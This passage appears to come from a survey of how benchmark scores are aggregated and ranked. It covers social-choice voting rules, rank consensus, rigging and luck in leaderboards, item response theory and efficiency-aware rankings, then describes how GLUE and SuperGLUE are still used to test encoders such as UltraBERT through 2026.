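A more radical answer is to throw the numbers away and keep only the order of the systems on each task. Each task then acts like a voter who ranks the candidates, and the question becomes how to count the votes, which economists and political scientists have studied for centuries under the name of social choice theory. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, apply eight such rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE. They explain the rules with a toy ranking of four systems on five tasks:

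| Task | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | D | A |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |

Five of the rules give the following winners:

| Rule | How it counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | A, with 2 |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for each place | B, with 9 |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 point for each place | A and B, with 2.75 each |
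| Threshold | Fewest last places | C, with none |
| Condorcet | Beats every rival on a majority of tasks | B, by 3 to 2 each time |

A is the specialist, first on two tasks and last on the other three. C never wins much but never fails badly. Each rule measures something different, so whoever picks the rule has to know what they want to measure.

On SuperGLUE, the plain mean put Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 first and people fourth among 22 entries. People came first under the plurality, Dowdall and Copeland rules, the last of which subtracts the number of rivals an entry loses to from the number it beats. Borda kept ERNIE first. People do well under most of these rules because no other entry had matched them on COPA, WSC and WiC, while their poor score on MultiRC only lowers their rank on that one task, however far behind they are. On GLUE, people rose from fifteenth place to second under the plurality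 and Dowdall rules.

Rofin and colleagues also computed a geometric mean for SuperGLUE, which ranked people fourth. Shavrina, who co-wrote the earlier claim, later helped publish this table, which contradicts it.

They then searched for task weightings that would make each system the winner, and for 10 of the 22 SuperGLUE entries they found one under which no rival beats the entry in a direct comparison. T5, for example, wins if accuracy on BoolQ and exact match on MultiRC each get half the weight. No weighting does this for RoBERTa, so whatever a user's priorities are, some other entry serves them at least as well.

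### Rankings as distances

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, look for the one order that disagrees least with all the task rankings. They call it the Kemeny consensus, after the mathematician who proposed the idea. Their toy example has three systems and six metrics on which lower numbers are better:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
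|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

System A has the highest total score, mainly because of task 3, where the scores are largest, but counting disagreements gives a different ranking. Each of the six tasks ranks three pairs of systems, which makes 18 comparisons. The order A, B, C contradicts 11 of them and the order C, B, A only 7, so the consensus is C, B, A.

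Finding the consensus takes too long when there are many systems, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it by adding up each system's ranks, which is equivalent to the Borda count. It gives the same answer here. They ranked 105 GLUE systems this way and by the plain mean, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.92. Kendall's correlation is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so the two methods disagree on roughly 4 pairs in 100. The top three were the same. For SuperGLUE the correlation was 0.91, though Colombo and colleagues, like Shavrina and Malykh, count the diagnostic sets as tasks.

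Rofin and colleagues report much lower agreement, with a correlation of only 0.45 between the arithmetic and the geometric mean on SuperGLUE. That figure conflicts with their finding that both means give the same top seven in the same order and the same bottom five, because two rankings of 22 systems that share this much cannot correlate below 0.52. Colombo and colleagues' figures are more believable. Among systems trained in similar ways, how scores are combined matters little near the top, but it matters a great deal for people, whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any model.

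The rank method was more stable when the set of tasks changed. Colombo and colleagues drew random selections of tasks and compared each selection's ranking with the ranking from all tasks. Rankings based on rank sums stayed closer to their full ranking than those based on the plain mean did. Rank methods are still in use. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a test of image models, averages each model's ranks because its tasks use metrics with different units and ranges.

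### Reasons to keep the plain mean

Unlike the mean, the Borda count has the defect that adding a system can reverse the order of two others. Suppose X beats Y on three tasks out of five, so that with only two systems X has 3 points and Y has 2. A third system, Z, is then added, and it finishes last on the three tasks that X wins and between Y and X on the other two. X now gets 2 points on each of the three tasks it wins and none on the others, for a total of 6. Y gets 1 point on each of those three tasks and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 7. Y now ranks above X, although neither system has changed and Z beats neither of them overall.

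Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding an entry reverses the order of two others. They started with two random entries, added the rest one at a time and counted how often the first two switched places. On SuperGLUE this happened about five times per run under Borda, about once under Copeland and never under the mean. A team could exploit this defect deliberately by submitting a weak variant of its own system.

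Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that no rule for combining rankings can avoid this problem entirely and also meet a few other modest conditions, such as that no single voter decides everything. The mean avoids the problem because it uses the size of the differences as well as the order, but it assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on another. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for a way around the theorem for benchmarks. It applies voting twice, first across the metrics on each data set and then across the data sets.

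Ranks also discard the size of each lead, which a reader may want to know. On SuperGLUE, DeBERTa leads people by 9.1 points on MultiRC and trails them by 0.4 on RTE, but a voting rule counts one win for each.

The mean is also easy to check, because anyone with the task scores can recompute it and see how much each task contributed, such as the 2.8 points that XLNet gained from WNLI. Other ways of combining scores often give similar rankings. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well language models use software tools for financial work, averages nine metrics after putting them on a common scale. Dropping any one metric or replacing the mean with the median left the top three of its 13 models unchanged, and the correlation with the published ranking never fell below 0.974.

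HELM, a large evaluation project for language models, first ranked models by mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. The organisers chose this measure because the tasks used different metrics. In 2025 a new HELM ranking used the mean score instead, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are compared, and a small difference in scores can change it a lot.

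### Rigging a ranking

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) give the best argument against that switch in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They imagine a developer who secretly trains a model on the test data of some tasks, and ask how many tasks it takes to reach first place. When models are ranked by their mean score, the smallest set of tasks is easy to find. The developer sorts the tasks by how many points the model could still gain on each, largest first, and works down the list until the gains cover the distance to the leader.

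The recipe can be applied to T5, the Google model that scored 89.3 on SuperGLUE in 2019. Its weakest task was MultiRC, where it scored 75.7. With the MultiRC answers alone, it could have gained 24.3 points on that task and 3.0 on the average. That would have raised its average to 92.3, above Vega v2, which led with 91.3 three years later. If models were ranked by the number of tasks they won, the same cheating would have brought T5 at most one more first place.

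Gordienko and colleagues ran the calculation for every model on two newer suites. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| Ranking rule | MMLU, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
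| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

They assume that training on a task's test data always brings a perfect score on that task and never harms the model on others. This favours the cheat, since real leaks often help only partly. The comparison between the four rules is still fair, because the same assumptions apply to all of them. Cheating matters most for models near the top, which need to cheat on the fewest tasks to come first.

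A mean score is easier than a win rate to rig by training on a few tasks, but a win rate is easier to change by adding models to the comparison. GLUE and SuperGLUE keep their test labels private, which makes the mean harder to rig, though the inputs of several tasks had been on the web for years.

### Lucky winners

A ranking overstates the score of the top system, even if nobody cheats. If ten systems that would each get 80% right in the long run are tested on 500 items, their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.8 points too high. Real systems tend to fail on the same hard items, so the true effect is smaller.

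Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of the leader's score in current rankings is due to luck. Using the results of all systems on all items, they repeatedly draw a random sample of items and rank the systems on it. Each time, they record how much better the sample's winner scores on the sample than on the full test. Their estimate is the average of these differences, adjusted for the smaller number of items.

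Across 14 rankings, the leader's score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point in seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well systems repair real software, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Correcting for the overstatement lowers their score to 78.3%. The test cannot rank the 13 systems in the leading group against each other. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

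To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on one half of a test and scored them again on the other half. Correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis for GLUE and SuperGLUE because it needs each system's result on every item, and those leaderboards show only task scores. The bias still applies to them in principle, and the top score on SuperGLUE rose by only one point between January 2021 and October 2022.

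### Weighing items by difficulty

So far every right answer within a task has counted the same. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives up that assumption as well. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied to language models, the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

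p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

β is the item's difficulty. α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises around that difficulty. γ is the chance that a very weak model guesses the answer.

For an invented yes-or-no item with difficulty β = 0, α = 2 and γ = 0.5, a model of ability −1 is right 56% of the time, one of ability 0 is right 75% of the time, and one of ability 1 is right 94% of the time. The item separates these three models well. If the difficulty is 3 instead, all three are right between 50% and 51% of the time, so the item barely separates them, and the same happens when an item is much too easy.

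Vania and colleagues, including Bowman, fitted the formula to 29 English data sets. They used 18 models of very different strength, each at five stages of fine-tuning, to get both good and bad answers to learn from. For each item they measured how steeply the curve rises at the best model's ability. A steep curve there means that the item can still separate the best model from a better one.

Most MNLI and CommitmentBank items did little to distinguish the strong models of 2021, which had already saturated both data sets. Yet MNLI still made up a ninth of the GLUE score and CommitmentBank an eighth of the SuperGLUE score. The evidence for CommitmentBank is thin, since only 28 test items were available. The data sets that best distinguished strong models, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a situation, were in neither suite.

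SuperGLUE's organisers chose tasks on which people were far ahead of BERT, but a large human lead does not guarantee that a test can rank the next generation of models. Over the 22 data sets with human scores, Vania and colleagues found that the human lead over RoBERTa correlated only weakly, at 0.21, with how well the items could separate strong models. A large lead can come from items that all models fail alike, or from wrong labels and vague instructions, which also distort human scores.

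Models with the same average can also rank differently once item difficulty is taken into account. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two models each got 83.3% of the items right, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because the items they got right differed in difficulty. A right answer to a hard item counts as stronger evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one. This is justified only if the model worked the answer out, since a leaked answer to a hard item raises the estimate just as much.

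Such estimates need many test-takers, and there are few language models compared with the millions of pupils who sit a school exam. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but does not add an independent respondent. The paper proposes using the probability that a model gives to the right option, where the developer reveals it, and combining this with right-or-wrong results from other models.

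*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with the help of surrounding software. It estimates each model's ability after removing the effects of task difficulty and of that software. On some tests, the ranking by estimated ability correlated at 0.85 or more with the ranking by average score. Where the two differ, the paper treats neither as the correct one. The average may be more useful to a buyer, who gets the model and the software together, and the estimate to a researcher who wants to know which model is better.

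### Size, speed and cost

All these methods rearrange scores for correctness. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky object that most users also care about what a model costs to run. They borrow the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and compare the leaderboard and the person who uses the model as consumers.

Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, speed or energy efficiency, but a model moves up a leaderboard only if it becomes accurate enough to overtake another model. Suppose that on some task a simple word-counting model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-type model 92%. A small, fast model scoring 85% might be what many users need, but it would rank second, with no credit for its size. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that, as a result, few such models will appear.

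"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" acknowledges that people build smaller, faster models anyway, but argues that the motive comes from users rather than the rankings. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. The paper proposes that leaderboards require entrants to report size, training time, speed and energy use, and let visitors rank models by their own weights. GLUE took a small step in this direction by listing parameter counts, though these do not affect the order.

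A case study by Rofin and colleagues shows how much the order can change. They fine-tuned seven fairly small models on GLUE, measured the computing time and power this took, and ran three tests of social bias. By average GLUE score, DeBERTa came first and RoBERTa second. When they gave performance a weight of 0.4 and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each, then applied the Borda rule, DistilBERT came first, followed by ALBERT and BERT. When they first ranked the models within each of the three criteria and then combined the three rankings, ALBERT won. DeBERTa did not come first in any ranking that included efficiency and fairness.

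An overall average also hides differences between tasks that matter to users with different needs. DeBERTa averaged 90.3 across SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and people averaged 89.8. DeBERTa led by 86.9 to 82.5 on the three reading tasks, but people led by 94.2 to 92.3 on the other five.

An average can understate the errors that a typical user meets. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains this with a bridge that has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but a walker spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a suite can give a model's weak area one task out of eight when users spend most of their time there.

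Some recent tests report cost alongside the score. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) has AI agents build small three-dimensional games and reports an estimated cost per task. The highest-scoring system cost $24.88 per task, while xAI's Grok 4.5 with its coding tool scored 1.3 points less and cost $7.99. The test has 77 tasks, so one task is worth 1.3 points.

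## Where GLUE and SuperGLUE are still used, 2022 to 2026

The last notable entries in the official GLUE and SuperGLUE rankings date from 2022. Researchers still use the tasks, mainly to test encoder models, which turn text into vectors for classification or search and do not generate text. They now usually compute the scores themselves, and these scores are not equivalent to those in the official rankings.

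### The last entries

In December 2021 Microsoft announced that its model T-NLRv5 led both the GLUE and SuperGLUE rankings. T-NLRv5 was the first system to match people on MNLI and RTE, the last two GLUE tasks on which people had stayed ahead. Vega v1, built by Wuhan University and JD, also led GLUE for a time, with a score of 91.3. By early November 2022 another Microsoft model, T-ULRv6, held first place on GLUE, according to Microsoft Research's *Research Focus* (2022). It was the first multilingual model to lead GLUE and the multilingual suite XTREME at the same time. The human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on GLUE by the time Declerck and colleagues checked.

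The last model to take the lead on SuperGLUE was Vega v2, in October 2022. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on a third-party site that tracks test results, lists no meaningful new entries since then and describes the suite as "effectively retired". The page is a weak source, because it also states that GLUE forced models to share parameters across tasks, although entrants could always use a separate model for each. Its claim that the suite is effectively retired is still plausible, because the developers of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models do not submit them. The lack of entries does not show whether the organisers' server still scores uploads.

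### Why developers of large models left

By 2022 SuperGLUE was saturated, and a new entry could gain a few tenths of a point at most.

The rankings also suited fine-tuned models better than chat models. Fine-tuning a separate copy of a chat model for each of SuperGLUE's eight tasks would produce a score for models that chatbot users never use. Submitting the model without fine-tuning was no more attractive, because GPT-3 had scored 17 points below T5 when tested that way in 2020.

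Developers turned to exams such as MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, and to agent tasks such as repairing software in SWE-bench. MMLU, released in 2020, was designed to be harder than GLUE. By 2025 it was also too easy for the leading models, and Humanity's Last Exam responded to this with 2,500 questions from specialists.

### Chat models on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks

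In early 2023 two research groups tested ChatGPT on SuperGLUE tasks without giving it solved examples. Declerck and colleagues collected the results, which are now out of date. The table compares them with the scores of the best BERT baseline of 2019 and the leading model of 2022, both fine-tuned.

| Task | BERT with related training, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2023 | Vega v2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
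| CB | 87.6 | 89.3 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 58.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 85.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 64.6 | 77.4 |

The CB figures are only roughly comparable because the BERT score averages accuracy with F1. ChatGPT beat a fine-tuned BERT on RTE and on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, but it was well behind the best fine-tuned systems on every task except BoolQ. Its low COPA score is probably due more to the prompt than to the model's ability.

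The newest results on GLUE's own tasks come from the 2026 study of shortcuts by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. The next table adds the larger UltraBERT, a fine-tuned encoder with 380 million parameters released in October 2026. All scores are accuracies on the public development sets.

| System | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| UltraBERT, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 |
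| RoBERTa (small), fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 |

UltraBERT scores highest on both RTE and MNLI, with less than a seventieth of the parameters of Qwen3.8-27B. On RTE, it leads Qwen by only about seven answers out of 277, and its developers chose their settings using those same 277 examples. Its lead on MNLI is more reliable because the development set is much larger.

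The language models did very well on the study's new pairs without the best-known cues, so UltraBERT's higher MNLI score does not make it better at inference. The language models' lower MNLI scores probably come in part from the labels, because a model that has only a prompt must guess where MNLI's annotators drew the line between "neutral" and "contradiction".

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) found the same kind of problem on other data. They tested typed decision models, a new kind of service that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. None of their 46 test sets is a GLUE task, but most have the same form, a text and a short list of labels. For each test set, they replaced the original paper's method with a decision model called Jev, gave it the paper's label definitions without training it, and kept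 the paper's metric.

Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. On INLI, an inference test with four labels, Jev scored 76.8 and the fine-tuned method scored 92.4. Jev most often fell short because the annotators had followed a rule that isn't clear from the label's name. In one set of hateful posts, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote supremacist groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150.

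The researchers then allowed 500 labelled training examples and a validation set on 13 harder cases. They measured how much of the gap between the prompted Jev and the original method each approach closed. For example, if the original method scored 90 and Jev scored 70, an approach that scored 80 would close half the gap.

| Approach | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa | 59% |
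| Jev with better questions, found by automatic search | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning still performs best, but when there are few labels, it works better on a large model than on an encoder.

Other comparisons point the same way, again on data from outside GLUE:

- In *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026), fine-tuned encoders beat two decision models by 5.2 to 14.2 points on the three tasks for which they had been trained. On 12 of 13 other tasks, a decision model beat classifiers that had only eight labelled examples per class.
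- *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) puts Jev 0.9 points behind a fine-tuned encoder on average, too small a gap to be sure of. The average hides large differences in both directions between data sets.
- *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that prompted models were as good as a fine-tuned BERT-type model on sentiment, or better. Most were worse at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

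*ltzGLUE* (2026), a suite for Luxembourgish, is the closest to GLUE in design. Fine-tuned encoders outperformed prompted models on tasks that depend on sentence structure, but prompted models did about as well on topic classification and entailment. The prompted models' answers also varied considerably with the wording of the prompt and from run to run.

### GLUE as the standard test for encoders

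Encoders are cheap to run on large volumes of text, so companies and researchers use them to search documents, filter training data and score other models' answers. *NeoBERT* (2025) acknowledges that the field has long known GLUE's limits, but reports a GLUE score because this is standard practice. Without a score, a new encoder would be hard to compare with BERT.

Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list the following scores. Each is an average over eight tasks.

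| Model | Date | Smaller version | Score | Larger version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110 million | 84.7 | 334 million | 85.2 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 125 million | 86.4 | 355 million | 88.9 |
| ModernBERT | December 2024 | 149 million | 88.4 | 395 million | 90.4 |
| NeoBERT | February 2025 | | | 222 million | 89.0 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 149 million | 88.9 | 395 million | 90.8 |
| UltraBERT | October 2026 | 152 million | 89.5 | 380 million | 91.0 |

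In the seven years after RoBERTa, the larger models gained only 2.1 points, while the smaller ones gained 3.1. The small UltraBERT now scores higher than the large RoBERTa with less than half the parameters.

GLUE is most useful in the experiments behind UltraBERT, where Park and colleagues kept the text and the tokeniser fixed and changed one part of the training at a time. In one experiment they varied the share of words hidden in pre-training, which was 15% for BERT, and tested a 150-million-parameter model on GLUE and on BEIR, a collection of search tests.

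| Test | 6% hidden | 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Hiding fewer words during training improves classification but worsens search. UltraBERT therefore trains on four passages with 5% of the words hidden for every one with 50% hidden, and has a separate output layer for each kind. This kept nearly all the advantages of both (89.4 for classification and 45.1 for search). The final models also learned from the predictions of a larger encoder with 1.3 billion parameters, but only on the passages with 5% hidden, because this did not help on the others.

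In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. The GLUE score stopped rising after one or two trillion, although the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words. Park and colleagues attribute the plateau to the encoders. Search scores levelled off too, and on six sets of multiple-choice questions a text generator of similar size kept improving with more training while their encoder did not. They did not run the generator on GLUE, so a ceiling in the test may still contribute to the plateau. It cannot fully explain the smaller models' plateau, since an encoder with 1.3 billion parameters reached 91.8.

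### What a "GLUE score" means now

None of the averages in these tables came from the GLUE server. The official score and UltraBERT's differ in almost every respect:

| | GLUE ranking | UltraBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nine | Eight, without WNLI |
| Items scored | Test sets with private labels | Public development sets |
| MRPC and QQP (paraphrase) | Mean of accuracy and F1 | Accuracy |
| STS-B (similarity) | Mean of Pearson and Spearman | Pearson |
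| MNLI | Mean of matched and mismatched | Matched |
| Who computes the score | The organisers' server | The model's developers |

Some of these changes raise a score without changing a single answer. GLUE's strongest launch model had an official score of 69.0. Dropping WNLI and using UltraBERT's metrics on the same answers gives

(18.9 + 91.6 + 77.3 + 85.3 + 72.8 + 75.6 + 81.7 + 61.2) / 8 = 70.6

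Leaving out WNLI accounts for only 0.5 of the extra 1.6 points. The rest comes from the metrics, mainly because accuracy on the Quora pairs was 22 points higher than F1.

BERT-large now has at least three GLUE scores. It scored 80.5 on the leaderboard, 82.1 on the server without WNLI, and 85.2 in UltraBERT's table, which takes the figure from a 2023 paper. More than half of the increase from 82.1 to 85.2 comes from RTE, where BERT-large went from 70.1 to 83.8. The likely reason is that researchers now commonly fine-tune a model on MNLI before RTE, which Devlin and colleagues did not do in 2018.

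There is good reason to leave out WNLI, because its development set is the one that misleads anyone who uses it to choose a model. But the omission makes comparison with the ranking impossible. UltraBERT's 91.0 without WNLI looks almost level with Vega v1's official 91.3 and well above the human 87.1. If UltraBERT gave the same answer to every WNLI question and scored 65.1, its average over nine tasks would be 88.1. If it matched RoBERTa's 89.0 on WNLI, the average would be 90.7. Even those averages would mix development and test results.

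A second problem is that developers also use the development sets to pick their settings. For each of the four small tasks, Park and colleagues tried 54 combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length, each from four random starts. They kept the best development score for each start and reported the median of the four. The median removes some of the luck of the random start, but not the advantage of choosing the best of 54 results on the same examples that supply the final score. The ranking avoided this problem by using a separate test set.

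Some researchers now consider it normal to test models on the validation set. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper about models small enough for tiny devices, does this because the official test labels are not public.

Baselines copied from other papers add to the confusion. *NeoBERT* has a table of development-set scores, but the BERT figures in it are those Devlin and colleagues got from the official server. Park and colleagues also copied most of their GLUE baselines. As a check, they fine-tuned Ettin themselves and came within 0.2 points of its published average at both model sizes.

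Before rounding, the larger UltraBERT scores 0.13 points above the larger Ettin's published result on GLUE. RTE alone contributes 0.14 points, from a difference of about three answers. The lead is nearly 0.4 points if the UltraBERT paper's own measurement of Ettin is used instead. GLUE cannot rank the two models with any confidence, but UltraBERT's advantage on search is much clearer.

One task can also favour a training method. Encoders such as DeBERTaV3 learn by spotting words that a second model has swapped for plausible alternatives. Park and colleagues took an encoder trained to predict hidden words and briefly continued its training this way. Its score on CoLA, the grammar task, rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven tasks rose from 91.2 to 91.7. CoLA accounted for three quarters of the rise in the eight-task average, from 87.5 to 89.2. Judging whether a sentence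 is acceptable is close to judging whether a word belongs in it, so the extra training was almost practice for CoLA. The researchers left CoLA out when they compared the two methods.

Even the set of tasks now varies between papers. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) uses all nine, including WNLI, to compare ways of preparing training text for a small GPT-2. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) uses eight. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), which studies what happens to a model after many small edits to its knowledge, uses six "subtasks" of GLUE, including MMLU, which was never part of GLUE. Before comparing two GLUE scores from different years, a reader has to check whether the tasks, split, metrics and fine-tuning recipe match, and often they do not.

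### Single tasks as ready-made test data

Other researchers ignore the average scores and use only the tasks they need. *SSMLoRA* (2025) uses tasks from both suites to test a variant of LoRA. The absolute score matters little in such work, because the aim is to find out whether one training method beats another on the same model and data.

BoolQ, SuperGLUE's set of yes-or-no questions, is one of the six question sets on which Park and colleagues compared their encoder with a text generator. It suits the comparison because each answer is a single word. They put the passage and question in a prompt ending with "Answer:", added up the model's probabilities for "yes", "Yes", "true" and "True", did the same for the negative forms, and chose the answer with the larger sum. They used BoolQ's validation questions, since the test labels are private, and averaged the result with those from MMLU and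 four other sets, none of them from SuperGLUE.
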